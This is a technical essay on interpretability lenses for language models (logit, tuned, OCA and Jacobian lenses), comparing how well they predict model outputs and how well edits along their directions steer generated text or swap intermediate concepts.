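A translator might respond to an edit when the model does not. Li and Janson suggest that the translator may be "extrapolating from spurious correlations", for example by using directions that predict what later attention layers will add. The coordinate c in the worked example is such a direction.

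The results are consistent with this diagnosis but do not confirm it, because the OCA lens differs from a translator in two ways. It cannot predict the effects of later attention, and it computes the later feed-forward steps exactly. Either difference could improve its causal scores.

In the upper layers, the second difference probably matters more. A loss below 0.01 after layer 35 means that replacing all later attention at the last token with constants barely changes GPT-2-XL's output. Later attention therefore adds little text-specific information that matters for the prediction, so a translator has little to gain by anticipating it. The OCA lens still did better in these layers, more likely because of the nonlinear steps or imperfect training of the translator. In lower layers, all of these explanations remain possible.

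An arithmetic experiment found a similar point in another model after which attention hardly matters. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) set attention outputs to zero at every token from a chosen layer through the last, layer 32, and left the feed-forward networks running. On three-digit additions that the model normally answers correctly, accuracy was essentially unchanged when the ablation began at layer 17 or later, but collapsed when it began at layer 16 or earlier. The test covers one narrow task and counts only correct answers, so it does not show that the whole output distribution would be preserved on ordinary text.

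Li and Janson trained a linear map to approximate the OCA lens and used it only to obtain a basis, but it could also distinguish between the explanations. The map is linear, like a translator, but its target depends only on the last token's hidden state and contains nothing from later attention, so there is no reason for the map to use a direction like c. If it responded to edits much better than the tuned lens, the main problem would be anticipation of attention, and if it did no better, the cause would lie in the nonlinear steps.

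### The choice of edits

In the main test, each lens had its own basis, so the two lenses were tested on different edits. The 2023 comparison of the tuned lens and the logit lens had the same weakness. An appendix to the 2024 study partly addresses it with four more kinds of edit.

| Edit | Direction | Change | Same edits for both lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis-aligned projection (main test) | One vector from the lens's basis | Component set to its average | No |
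| Basis-aligned perturbation | One vector from the lens's basis | Random amount added | No |
| Basis-aligned resampling | The top 100 basis vectors together | Components taken from another text | No |
| Random projection | Drawn at random using the covariance of the hidden states | Component set to its average | Yes |
| Random perturbation | Drawn at random using the covariance of the hidden states | Random amount added | Yes |

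The OCA lens did better on all of them. The random edits are the most informative for comparing the lenses, because their directions come from neither lens. But they are drawn according to the covariance, which favours directions along which hidden states vary most. If a few dimensions hold most of the variance, as in Pythia 12B, most of the random edits will be alike.

The amount each perturbation adds comes from the same distribution for every direction, which also addresses the objection that variance alone could make a lens and a model agree about which directions matter. Li and Janson scaled these amounts so that the model's output changed by a KL divergence of about 0.2 on average.

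But the random amounts introduce a shared factor of their own, because each draw affects both the lens and the model, and larger draws change both outputs more. For small edits, the change in KL divergence grows with the square of the amount. Even if the lens's and the model's sensitivities were unrelated across directions, and each had a standard deviation equal to its mean, the magnitude correlation would still be 0.4. A high score is therefore less impressive in itself, but the shared amounts don't explain why one lens scores higher than the other on the same random edits.

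Every edit in the retest changes only the last token's hidden state, so the model's response cannot include the effects of editing earlier tokens, effects that complicated the influence test on Pythia 410M. The restriction also excludes many edits that researchers want to make. For example, replacing "trumpet" with "guitar" by editing the hidden state at "Miles Davis" works through attention in later layers. Both lenses read only the last token's state at the edited layer, so this edit doesn't change their input. The same applies to the part of a steering edit that acts on earlier tokens.

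### Trained constants and the model's own computation

The OCA lens uses the model's own weights, which gives it an advantage that grows with depth. As fewer attention layers remain, its computation and its responses to edits become more like the model's. Its high causal scores in the upper layers are therefore partly a result of how it is built. The tuned lens scores lower than a lens that shares most of the model's remaining steps, but this doesn't mean its scores are low in absolute terms.

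Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants trained in optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for a task. They tested whether constants alone could produce the behaviour in arbitrary parts of the network, though they ran this test on circuits and not on the lens. Circuits are small subnetworks that carry out a task while constants replace everything else. On the sentences about Mary and John, a selected circuit in GPT-2 Small had a KL divergence of 0.18 from the full model, while random circuits of similar size averaged 2.72, so the constants alone were not enough. They trained the constants for only 200 batches in this comparison, but a smaller check suggested that further training would help the random circuits little.

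The OCA lens is also less convenient than a translator for editing a model. It is nonlinear, so the direction that raises a token's logit fastest depends on the hidden state, and finding that direction requires a gradient through the remaining feed-forward networks. The retest shows that a lens can match the model's responses more closely, but the lens that does so doesn't provide a fixed set of directions to edit along.

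### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between the two lenses, but *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, uses optimal ablation as one of its ablation methods for finding circuits. MIB's version also starts from the mean and trains by gradient descent, but it minimises the language-modelling loss on the task instead of the divergence from the model's own output.

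*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested the tuned lens as a guide to choosing the layer for a steering edit. It trained tuned lenses on three models of about 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens. The logit lens was the better guide to which layers to steer at, while the tuned lens was more informative about where a concept first emerges. A translator can thus make a concept readable at a layer where adding a direction for it does not yet work well. The study compared layers, not the translators' own directions, so it does not show whether anticipation of later attention is the reason.

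## Steering text by inverting the lens

A lens converts a hidden state into token scores. Inverting the lens converts a desired change in those scores into an edit to the hidden state, so a researcher can choose a word and use the lens to find the direction of the edit. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues used the logit lens and the tuned lens this way to steer the text that language models write in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). With the tuned lens, the edit directions come from the translator.

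### From token scores back to a hidden state

Bhalla and colleagues describe each method as an encoder, which turns a hidden state x into a list of readable features z, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a hidden state. For a lens, the features are the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary. An edit takes four steps:

1. Multiply the hidden state by a matrix D to get the scores, z = xD. For the logit lens, D is the unembedding. For the tuned lens, it is the translator's matrix combined with the unembedding.
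2. Choose a token, such as "coffee", and replace its score with α × max(z), where max(z) is the highest score of any token.
3. Multiply the changed list of scores by D⁺, the pseudoinverse of D, to get a new hidden state.
4. Put this state in place of the old one, run the remaining layers and generate text.

The new score depends on max(z) because a fixed value could have very different effects on different texts. The factor α sets the strength, and researchers have to tune it for each method and model.

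A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so usually no hidden state produces exactly the scores from step 2. The pseudoinverse gives the closest match, in which the chosen token gets only part of the requested increase. If step 2 raises the score of token i by c, the lens's score for that token on the new state rises by

pᵢ × c

where pᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of D⁺D. This matrix is a projection, so its diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to its rank, which is at most the number of entries in the hidden state. In Llama2-7b, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries and whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the average pᵢ is therefore at most 4,096/32,000, or 0.13. In Gemma2-2b, which has 2,304 entries and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, it is at most 0.009.

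Bhalla and colleagues write that any α above 1 makes the chosen token the dominant feature. This is true of the list in step 2, but not always of the hidden state from step 3. Suppose the highest score is 20, and "coffee" has a score of 2 and the average pᵢ. Then α must exceed about 7 in Llama2-7b, and about 100 in Gemma2-2b, for "coffee" to have the highest score in the new state. The edit is still selective, because in Llama2-7b the score of a token with the average pᵢ rises about 70 times as much as the other scores typically change.

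Since step 2 changes a single score, step 3 adds a multiple of one fixed vector, the token's row of D⁺. Editing with a lens therefore resembles ordinary steering, except that the multiple depends on the text.

The decoder can also change the hidden state even if nobody edits a score. The full pseudoinverse would recover the original state exactly from unchanged scores, but inverting the full matrix is numerically unstable. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use a low-rank version, which drops the components of the state that affect the scores least. This loss may help explain their finding that coherence drops sharply even with small lens edits.

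In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use a simple remedy when editing with sparse autoencoders. They compute the difference between the hidden state and its reconstruction before the edit, then add it back afterward. With a lens, the same correction would leave only the intended step along the token's vector.

### Prompts, topics and measures

Bhalla and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on 210 open-ended prompts about subjects such as poetry, travel, nature and science. One prompt was "What is your favorite dad joke?" They avoided questions with a single right answer, such as solving an integral, because a good answer would not mention an unrelated topic such as unicorns. For each of ten topics that a word can name, they tried to make the models mention it in a 30-token continuation. They deliberately chose easy conditions and regard the results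 as a kind of upper bound on what the methods can do.

They compared the lenses with several other methods:

- Sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The features come from training without labels, so people or language models have to work out afterwards what each one stands for.
- Linear probes, whose weights serve as the direction to add.
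- Steering vectors.
- ReFT-r1, a method from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to produce it when added to the hidden state.
- Prompting, which asks the model for the topic in words.

The main measure is the intervention success rate, the share of edits after which the topic appears in the text. A second measure, the probability of tokens related to the topic, can show an effect even if the model generates none of them.

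The factor α means something different for each method, so the comparison uses the size of the edit relative to the hidden state. If the hidden state has length 50 and the edit moves it by 10, the relative size is 0.2. Two edits of equal length can still do very different amounts of damage.

Bhalla and colleagues used another model, Llama3.1-8b, to score coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. They checked these scores against human raters and a rule-based grammar checker. Without the coherence score, an edit that made the steered model repeat "coffee" 30 times would count as a complete success.

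### Success and coherence

The logit lens and tuned lens generally did better than sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors. For edits of the same relative size, the logit lens usually had the highest success rate. The main exception was Gemma2-2b, where ReFT-r1 did better. The paper lists no settings for a tuned lens on Gemma2-2b, so the evidence about translators appears to come from the other three models.

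Even with prompts and topics chosen to be easy, the success rate was about 0.5 for the logit lens and about 0.6 for the tuned lens when coherence stayed within one point of its level without edits. Stronger edits can raise the success rate, but they reduce coherence. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits.

The translator's contribution is modest. The logit lens, which needs no training, came within about 10 percentage points of the tuned lens when coherence was near normal. Edits also worked better at later layers.

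Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes and steering vectors do worse because they pick up spurious correlations. They attribute the autoencoders' results to labelling errors, since a feature labelled "coffee" may respond to something else. The features of a lens don't have to be labelled because each one already corresponds to a token.

The test also suits the lenses particularly well, because its topics are words and an edit succeeds if the topic appears in the text. A lens's directions come from a matrix that scores words for output, while a probe's direction only has to separate texts about a topic, such as coffee, from other texts. The lenses' lead is therefore evidence about getting a model to produce particular words, and it may not extend to changing the model's tone or intentions.

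### Goals without a token

A lens cannot directly express a goal that no single token represents. In case studies on more complex goals, including religion and gender, Bhalla and colleagues found that the lenses could not express French as a token. Raising the score of "French" promotes that English word rather than making the model write in French. A researcher could raise the scores of many common French words together, but would have to choose the words, and the edit would favour all of them at every position regardless of grammar.

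Long or rare words cause a similar problem. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several pieces. The piece "photo" also begins many other words, so a high score for it doesn't identify the concept, and an edit that raises the score doesn't single out the concept either.

For the same topics, edits made with a lens were nearly orthogonal to edits made with sparse autoencoders. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so the two kinds of edit have little more in common than random directions would.

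This may be because the methods construct their directions differently. A lens's direction depends on which changes raise a token's score. An autoencoder's decoder learns directions that rebuild ordinary hidden states, so it describes how a feature appears in them. Jørgensen and Hansen use the decoder to edit for this reason, citing Haufe and colleagues' distinction between reading weights and patterns. The directions would also differ if the autoencoder's feature were mislabeled and stood for something other than the topic.

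If both edits make the model write about coffee, the model has no single "coffee direction" that both methods approximate. One direction might directly raise the probability of the word "coffee", while another might change how later layers represent the subject of the text. So a successful edit along one direction is not evidence that the other direction is wrong.

### What the appearance of a word shows

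A successful edit shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the model itself uses this direction to represent the topic, because an edit can change the output even if no later layer responds to it.

Suppose that a researcher adds a vector δ after some layer. Because later layers only add to the residual stream, the final hidden state is

old final state + δ + changes in the later updates

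If δ doesn't change the later layers' outputs, the last term is zero, but the unembedding still receives δ. Before normalisation, each token's logit changes by the dot product of δ and that token's unembedding vector. The logit lens computes the same quantity, so an edit that raises the lens's score for "coffee" can put the word into the text by this direct path alone.

If the tuned lens's translator is invertible and the pseudoinverse is complete, the vector for a token is the logit lens's vector multiplied by the inverse translator. This vector would have its full effect only if the later layers transformed it roughly as the translator predicts, so success with the tuned lens could be stronger evidence about later computation than success with the logit lens. But translators start as the identity and training pulls them towards it, so the two lenses may still produce similar vectors, and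 the direct path may explain much of the success of both.

One could measure an edit's direct effect by repeating the edit while holding all later updates at their values from the unedited run. If "coffee" still became the most likely token, the direct effect would be enough to explain the result. Otherwise, the later layers' response to the edit would be part of the explanation.

The generated text makes it harder to tell whether the edit did more than insert a word. Once "coffee" has appeared, it becomes part of the model's input, and the model may continue with a sensible sentence about a café even if the edit had no other effect.

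Results from difference-of-means steering fit this account. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measured the logit lens's accuracy on 24 kinds of question with one-token answers. Across these kinds, accuracy at the lens's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. The paper's explanation is that a direction works if the unembedding already assigns it to the intended token.

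The study also found cases where a hidden state contained the answer but steering failed. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," a small neural network could read the next item from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B with 91 per cent accuracy. But the logit lens gave no correct answers before layer 18, and steering at the middle layer had no effect.

Lens accuracy and steering success both increase towards the output, so depth accounts for part of the relationship between them across layers. In data pooled from five kinds of task on Gemma-2-2B, their rank correlation was 0.78. The partial correlation controlling for layer, computed on values rather than ranks, was 0.51. This result supports output alignment as one condition for successful steering, but the edits came from average hidden states, not from a lens.

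A stricter test would swap an intermediate concept, which the model needs to reach the answer but which isn't the answer itself. For a question about the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands, replacing "Italy" with "France" should lead to "Paris". If the edit only made the model output "France", it would have inserted a word without changing the calculation. A success rate that counts how often the topic appears can't distinguish these two outcomes.

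### Reconciling the results with the 2026 survey

Barez and colleagues call the usefulness of the two lenses for intervention "largely absent". Taken literally, this conflicts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. The claim and the success rates can be reconciled by distinguishing between what the lenses were designed for, what an added decoder can do, and what a successful edit explains.

The survey contrasts the logit lens and tuned lens with the Jacobian lens, which comes with a direction for each token that researchers can add to the hidden state. The original logit lens and tuned lens produce only scores, so Bhalla and colleagues had to add the pseudoinverse, choose its rank and tune the edit's strength. The survey accurately describes the two lenses in their original form as primarily decoding tools, but researchers can use their matrices to construct edits that often work.

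The survey also holds explanations to a stricter standard. It treats successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because an edit can affect several features or work through an unintended path. By this standard, the results show that lens directions influence what a model writes, but they don't show that the scores describe the steps by which the model normally reaches an answer.

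For steering vectors, the survey recommends checking whether an edit's predicted effects match its observed effects. Bhalla and colleagues did not make this comparison for the lenses. An edit counts as successful if the topic appears, so a lens can have a high success rate even if it badly mispredicts how much the token's probability rises or what happens to other tokens.

The survey's wording is too strong if it means that edits based on these lenses do not work. It is easier to defend as a judgement about how useful the edits are in practice, since prompting worked better even on simple topics.

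### Steering methods after AxBench

Larger benchmarks have since compared steering methods, but they did not include the lenses. Wu and colleagues' AxBench covers 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers of each model. A language model scores each response from 0 to 2 separately for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores zero on any of them, for example by ignoring the instruction, gets zero overall.

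AxBench also measures how well each method detects a concept. In the table, detection is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Both columns are averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
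| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes and differences of means were almost equally good at detection, but the probes' steering score was less than half as high. Choosing autoencoder features for detection greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. These comparisons show the gap between detection and steering on a much larger set of concepts than the ten topics. They are also consistent with Bhalla and colleagues' finding that prompting is hard to outperform.

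Poor labels explain some of the autoencoders' weak results. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, autoencoder steering scored below prompting on AxBench but close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights. Their procedure also discards features that seem unlikely to steer well and keeps only the best matches, so the result shows that some features can steer effectively, but not that an autoencoder has a good feature for any concept a user might request.

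A-PSR, the most successful recent method on AxBench, imitates prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that an instruction in the prompt strongly changes the hidden states of some tokens and barely affects others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. A-PSR learns two vectors for each layer. One is used to compute the strength of the edit from the current hidden state, and the other gives the edit's direction. The method can therefore use different directions for reading and writing, whereas a linear probe uses its weights for both.

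At layer 20, A-PSR scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The gains came from stronger expression of the concepts, but on the smaller model, relevance to the instruction dropped noticeably.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result using a wider set of measures. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two models, and measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests as well as fluency and relevance. Every method that edits hidden states and expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised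 scale.

This trade-off depended largely on the strength of the edit, since stronger edits generally increased both concept expression and side effects. With non-English prompts, the output often still expressed the concept, but relevance and fluency suffered more than with English ones. The coherence test on the ten topics would miss many of these effects, because a 30-token continuation can read well even if the same edit impairs the model's arithmetic or its refusal of harmful requests.

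Neither AxBench nor the comparison of 23 methods includes the logit lens or the tuned lens, so how they rank against current methods is unknown. The indirect evidence is that ReFT-r1 did better than the lens edits on Gemma2-2b but scored well below prompting on AxBench. Lens edits are therefore unlikely to match prompting on the benchmark's concepts, many of which have no single token. Testing this directly would require choosing which token or tokens stand for each concept, and a poor choice could lower a lens's score just as a poor label lowers an autoencoder's.

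## The tuned lens against the average Jacobian

Swapping an intermediate concept, as in the earlier example of "Italy" and "France", tests whether an edit changes a step in the model's calculation. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced the Jacobian lens, whose matrix is an average of derivatives. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used concept swaps to compare it with the logit lens and the tuned lens.

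The tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network. But edits along the Jacobian lens's directions produced the intended answer substantially more often than edits along those of the other two lenses.

### An average of derivatives

A small change to the hidden state of token i after layer l changes the final-layer hidden state of the same token and, through attention, of every later token j. The Jacobian ∂h_final,j / ∂hₗ,i describes this change to first order. The lens matrix for layer l is its average over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data, and over all pairs of tokens in which j is not earlier than i:

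Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,j / ∂hₗ,i

To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

JacobianLens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

W_U has one row per vocabulary token. Setting Jₗ to the identity gives the logit lens. Like a translator, Jₗ is a square matrix specific to each layer, but it comes without a constant term and is not fitted to make the lens's output match the model's.

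Backpropagation yields the matrix one row at a time. For each row, one sums an entry of the final hidden state over all tokens of the prompt and differentiates the sum with respect to the hidden states at every earlier layer. Later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so only the token pairs that the definition allows contribute. Each backward pass gives one row for every layer, so a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state needs 4,096 passes per prompt, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 prompts. The prompts total only 128,000 tokens, compared with about 65 million for a tuned lens.

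The published code differs slightly from the formula. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the code sums the effects on later tokens instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 tokens of each prompt because their hidden states have unusual statistics. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant has almost no effect on the readout, since the normalisation removes the constant.

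The lens direction for a token is the token's row of W_UJₗ. It is the transposed direction from the earlier example with four edits, but uses an average derivative instead of the translator's matrix. If the effects are linear and the final normalisation is left out, adding this direction to a hidden state gives the largest average increase in the token's logit, at the current position or later in the text, of any edit of the same length.

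### Exchanging two concepts

A swap replaces one concept with another and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

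The procedure has three steps:

1. Place the lens directions of the source token s and the target token t side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [vₛ vₜ].
2. Compute the hidden state's coordinates along them, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.
3. Exchange the two coordinates and write the difference back into the hidden state.

Suppose that the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (3.6, 0.8, 2). The dot products with the two directions are 3.6 and 2.8, but they overstate how much "ant" the state contains, because the directions overlap. The pseudoinverse separates them and gives c = (3, 1), since

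3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0)

The remaining (0, 0, 2) is at right angles to both directions. Exchanging the coordinates gives 1 and 3, and the new hidden state is

1 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (2.8, 2.4, 2)

The dot products are now 2.8 for "spider" and 3.6 for "ant". The swap can also change the scores of other tokens. A third token with the direction (0, 1, 0), for example, goes from 0.8 to 2.4. In general, the edit is

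h′ = h + (cₛ − cₜ)(vₜ − vₛ)

so its size depends on how much the two coordinates differ, and a hidden state with equal amounts of both stays the same.

Researchers usually make the swap at every token of the prompt and in a range of layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the lens matrix is an average over positions, so the lens does not determine which tokens to edit.

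### Recovering intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues first compared the lenses as reading tools. They used six sets of prompts, and each prompt should lead the model to compute a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the model's predicted next token. The sets covered multi-hop questions, translation between languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhymes planned in advance, associations and misspelled words. A lens scored well if it ranked the concept near the top in at least one layer.

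The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. The readings for those two sets come from a full stop and a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept.

This test necessarily puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage. A translator that matched the model's output perfectly would show that output at every layer, but the test uses only prompts where the output differs from the concept being sought. The low score shows that the tuned lens is a poor tool for finding intermediate steps, not that its training failed.

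The ranking also varies between models. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) ran the same six sets on Pythia-2.8B and on Mamba-2, a recurrent model of similar size. In its version of the score, a lens that always ranks the concept first gets 1, and a lens whose best rank is always 10 gets about 0.5.

| Prompts | Pythia: Jacobian | Pythia: logit | Pythia: tuned | Mamba-2: Jacobian | Mamba-2: logit | Mamba-2: tuned |
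|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 0.470 | 0.296 | 0.353 | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.441 |
| Multilingual | 0.324 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.446 |
| Arithmetic | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.674 | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.666 |
| Rhymes | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| Associations | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Misspellings | 0.377 | 0.287 | 0.239 | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.279 |

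In Pythia, the Jacobian lens again did best throughout, but the tuned lens beat the logit lens on five of the six sets. In Mamba-2, none of the three was consistently best. Mamba-2 also carries information from token to token in a separate recurrent state, and a Jacobian lens built for that state scored higher than all three lenses in the table on every set.

### Mars and red

One of Anthropic's multi-hop prompts has the answer "red", which the model reaches through "Mars". From the lower to the upper layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 per cent of the model's depth it produces fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 per cent of the depth onwards. It also shows "Mars" in some layers, but only at lower ranks.

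Gurnee and colleagues call this "skipping ahead", and it follows from the training loss. Suppose a middle layer holds "Mars" at 1,000 places in ordinary text, and the model's next token is "red" at 60 of them and "Mars" at 20. Across these places, a lens gets a lower loss by ranking "red" above "Mars". If the hidden state also shows that a colour should come next, the evidence for "red" is even stronger. The lens then predicts the result of a step that the model has not yet carried out.

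The tuned lens's direction for "Mars" is therefore a poor guide to editing the model's representation of the planet. The direction distinguishes hidden states from which the model is about to output "Mars". A state in which the model is using "Mars" to work out a colour may contain little of that direction. For the same reason, the direction for "red" may contain part of whatever the model uses to represent Mars.

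Derivatives are less prone to this. In public comments, an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work attributed the difference to the size of the change. Regression finds what the final layer usually contains when the model is representing Mars, including everything that later layers derive from it, such as the planet's colour. A derivative measures the effect of adding slightly more "Mars" while the model processes an arbitrary text. The colour is irrelevant to most texts, and the change is too small to start the later steps that would derive it.

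In small open models, the Jacobian lens can also show a concept at an earlier layer than the logit lens does. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, uses the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on a 34-layer version of Gemma 3. The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26.

### Edits along the three sets of directions

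A lens can display a concept even if its direction for that concept isn't the one the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ablated each lens's direction for the intermediate concept, setting the hidden state's component along it to zero, and measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence. On the multi-hop prompts, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as ablating either of the other lenses' directions. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so twice the divergence corresponds to a logit change about 1.4 times as large.

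Ablation is the weaker of the two causal tests. It sets the component to zero instead of to its average, so a nearly constant component can appear important. The Jacobian lens also has a built-in advantage, because its directions come from derivatives of the output and therefore tend to be ones the output is sensitive to. Ablating the directions of unrelated words would show how much of the difference is specific to the concept.

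Swaps are harder to explain by sensitivity alone, because the edit has to lead to one particular new answer. In all three sizes of Claude tested, swaps produced this answer substantially more often along the Jacobian lens's directions than along those of the logit lens or the tuned lens. A separate experiment tested the Jacobian lens alone on 50 two-hop questions. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *MicroLens* reports that the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens extends to factual questions in the much smaller Gemma-3-4B.

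The direction for an intermediate concept might already contain the answer. If the direction for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", the swap would insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers at different depths. If overlap were responsible, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier. The invited review replicated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and found some prompts where both swaps worked about equally well, so overlap may still explain the result for individual questions.

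In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used concept directions that did not come from a lens. For each intermediate concept, they took the mean hidden state on prompts that imply it and subtracted the mean over all the concepts. They then split this difference into a combination of at most 25 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder, and used each part for swaps on 90 two-hop questions.

| Part used for the swap | Trials with the intended answer |
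|---|---|
| The two tokens' Jacobian lens directions | 60% |
| The combination of Jacobian lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The combination accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance of the concept's direction but produced most of the effect. When the remainder had an effect, it was mostly because later layers used it to rebuild the concept along the lens's directions. This is better evidence than the ablation that the lens identifies something the model uses, because the experiment took the concept's representation from ordinary hidden states and only divided it in two.

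### The best predictor of the output

The ranking of the three lenses changed when the researchers compared their predictions with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens had the lowest KL divergence at every depth, while the Jacobian lens had a higher divergence than even the logit lens at most depths. The earlier two-number example produced the same reversal.

The Jacobian lens also predicts poorly for a simpler reason. It has no constant, which in the early layers accounts for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the directions of the tuned lens and the logit lens had an average cosine of about 0.9. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant from the tuned lens, the divergence between its predictions and those of the logit lens fell almost to zero. The trained matrix was therefore close to the identity, and the improvement came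 from adding the same vector to every hidden state.

A trained constant might improve the Jacobian lens's predictions in the same way, without changing any of its directions. So comparing predictions in these layers is poor evidence about which matrix is better for editing.

It also means that editing with the tuned lens in early layers is nearly the same as editing with the logit lens. The similarity could partly come from training, since weight decay pulls the translator's matrix towards the identity.

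In the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's directions are almost orthogonal to those of the other two lenses, and its readouts are noisy. Between about 38 and 58 per cent of the depth, the average cosine similarity between the Jacobian lens's directions and the logit lens's rises from near zero to around 0.7. All three lenses converge in the last few layers. The choice of lens therefore matters most in the middle of the model, where an intermediate concept is present and several later layers can still use it.

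### Derivatives or later tokens

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in how their matrices are computed and in which tokens they account for. The tuned lens's translators are trained to predict only the next token, while the Jacobian lens includes effects on all later tokens. A concept that the model will use ten words from now can therefore appear in the Jacobian lens even if it doesn't affect the next token.

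Gurnee and colleagues tried versions of their lens that used only the effect on the same token or only the effects on later tokens, and described the results as fairly consistent across these choices. The invited reviewer read the results differently, because the same-token version was only mildly better than the logit lens on the test of recovering concepts. This suggests that the effects on later tokens account for most of the full lens's advantage over the logit lens on that test.

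Yan and colleagues provide evidence for the opposite view. They counted the combinations of layer and token at which an intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten words in Qwen3-8B, using lenses built from 200 examples. The average count was 18.7 for the ordinary Jacobian lens, 17.1 when they kept only same-token derivatives, and 15.0 when they removed those derivatives. On this measure, same-token effects were enough for most of the readout. The count rises with the number of places a concept appears, whereas Anthropic's score depends on the single best layer, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

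Training a tuned lens to predict tokens further ahead would help show whether its swaps fail because it is fit to correlations or because of its usual next-token target. If the swaps still failed, the correlations would be the more likely cause. If they succeeded, much of the tuned lens's disadvantage would come from the target.

A change to a hidden state can alter both the content that attention moves and the tokens it takes that content from. Gurnee and colleagues built a version of the lens that held the attention patterns fixed while computing derivatives, so that only the content could change. This version could have a somewhat larger causal effect than the standard one, so including every route by which a state influences the output doesn't always produce a better direction for editing.

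### What the average leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over prompts to isolate the model's general readiness to output a word. The derivative on a single prompt also reflects the particular use of the concept in that context. They found that a lens built from as few as ten prompts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens.

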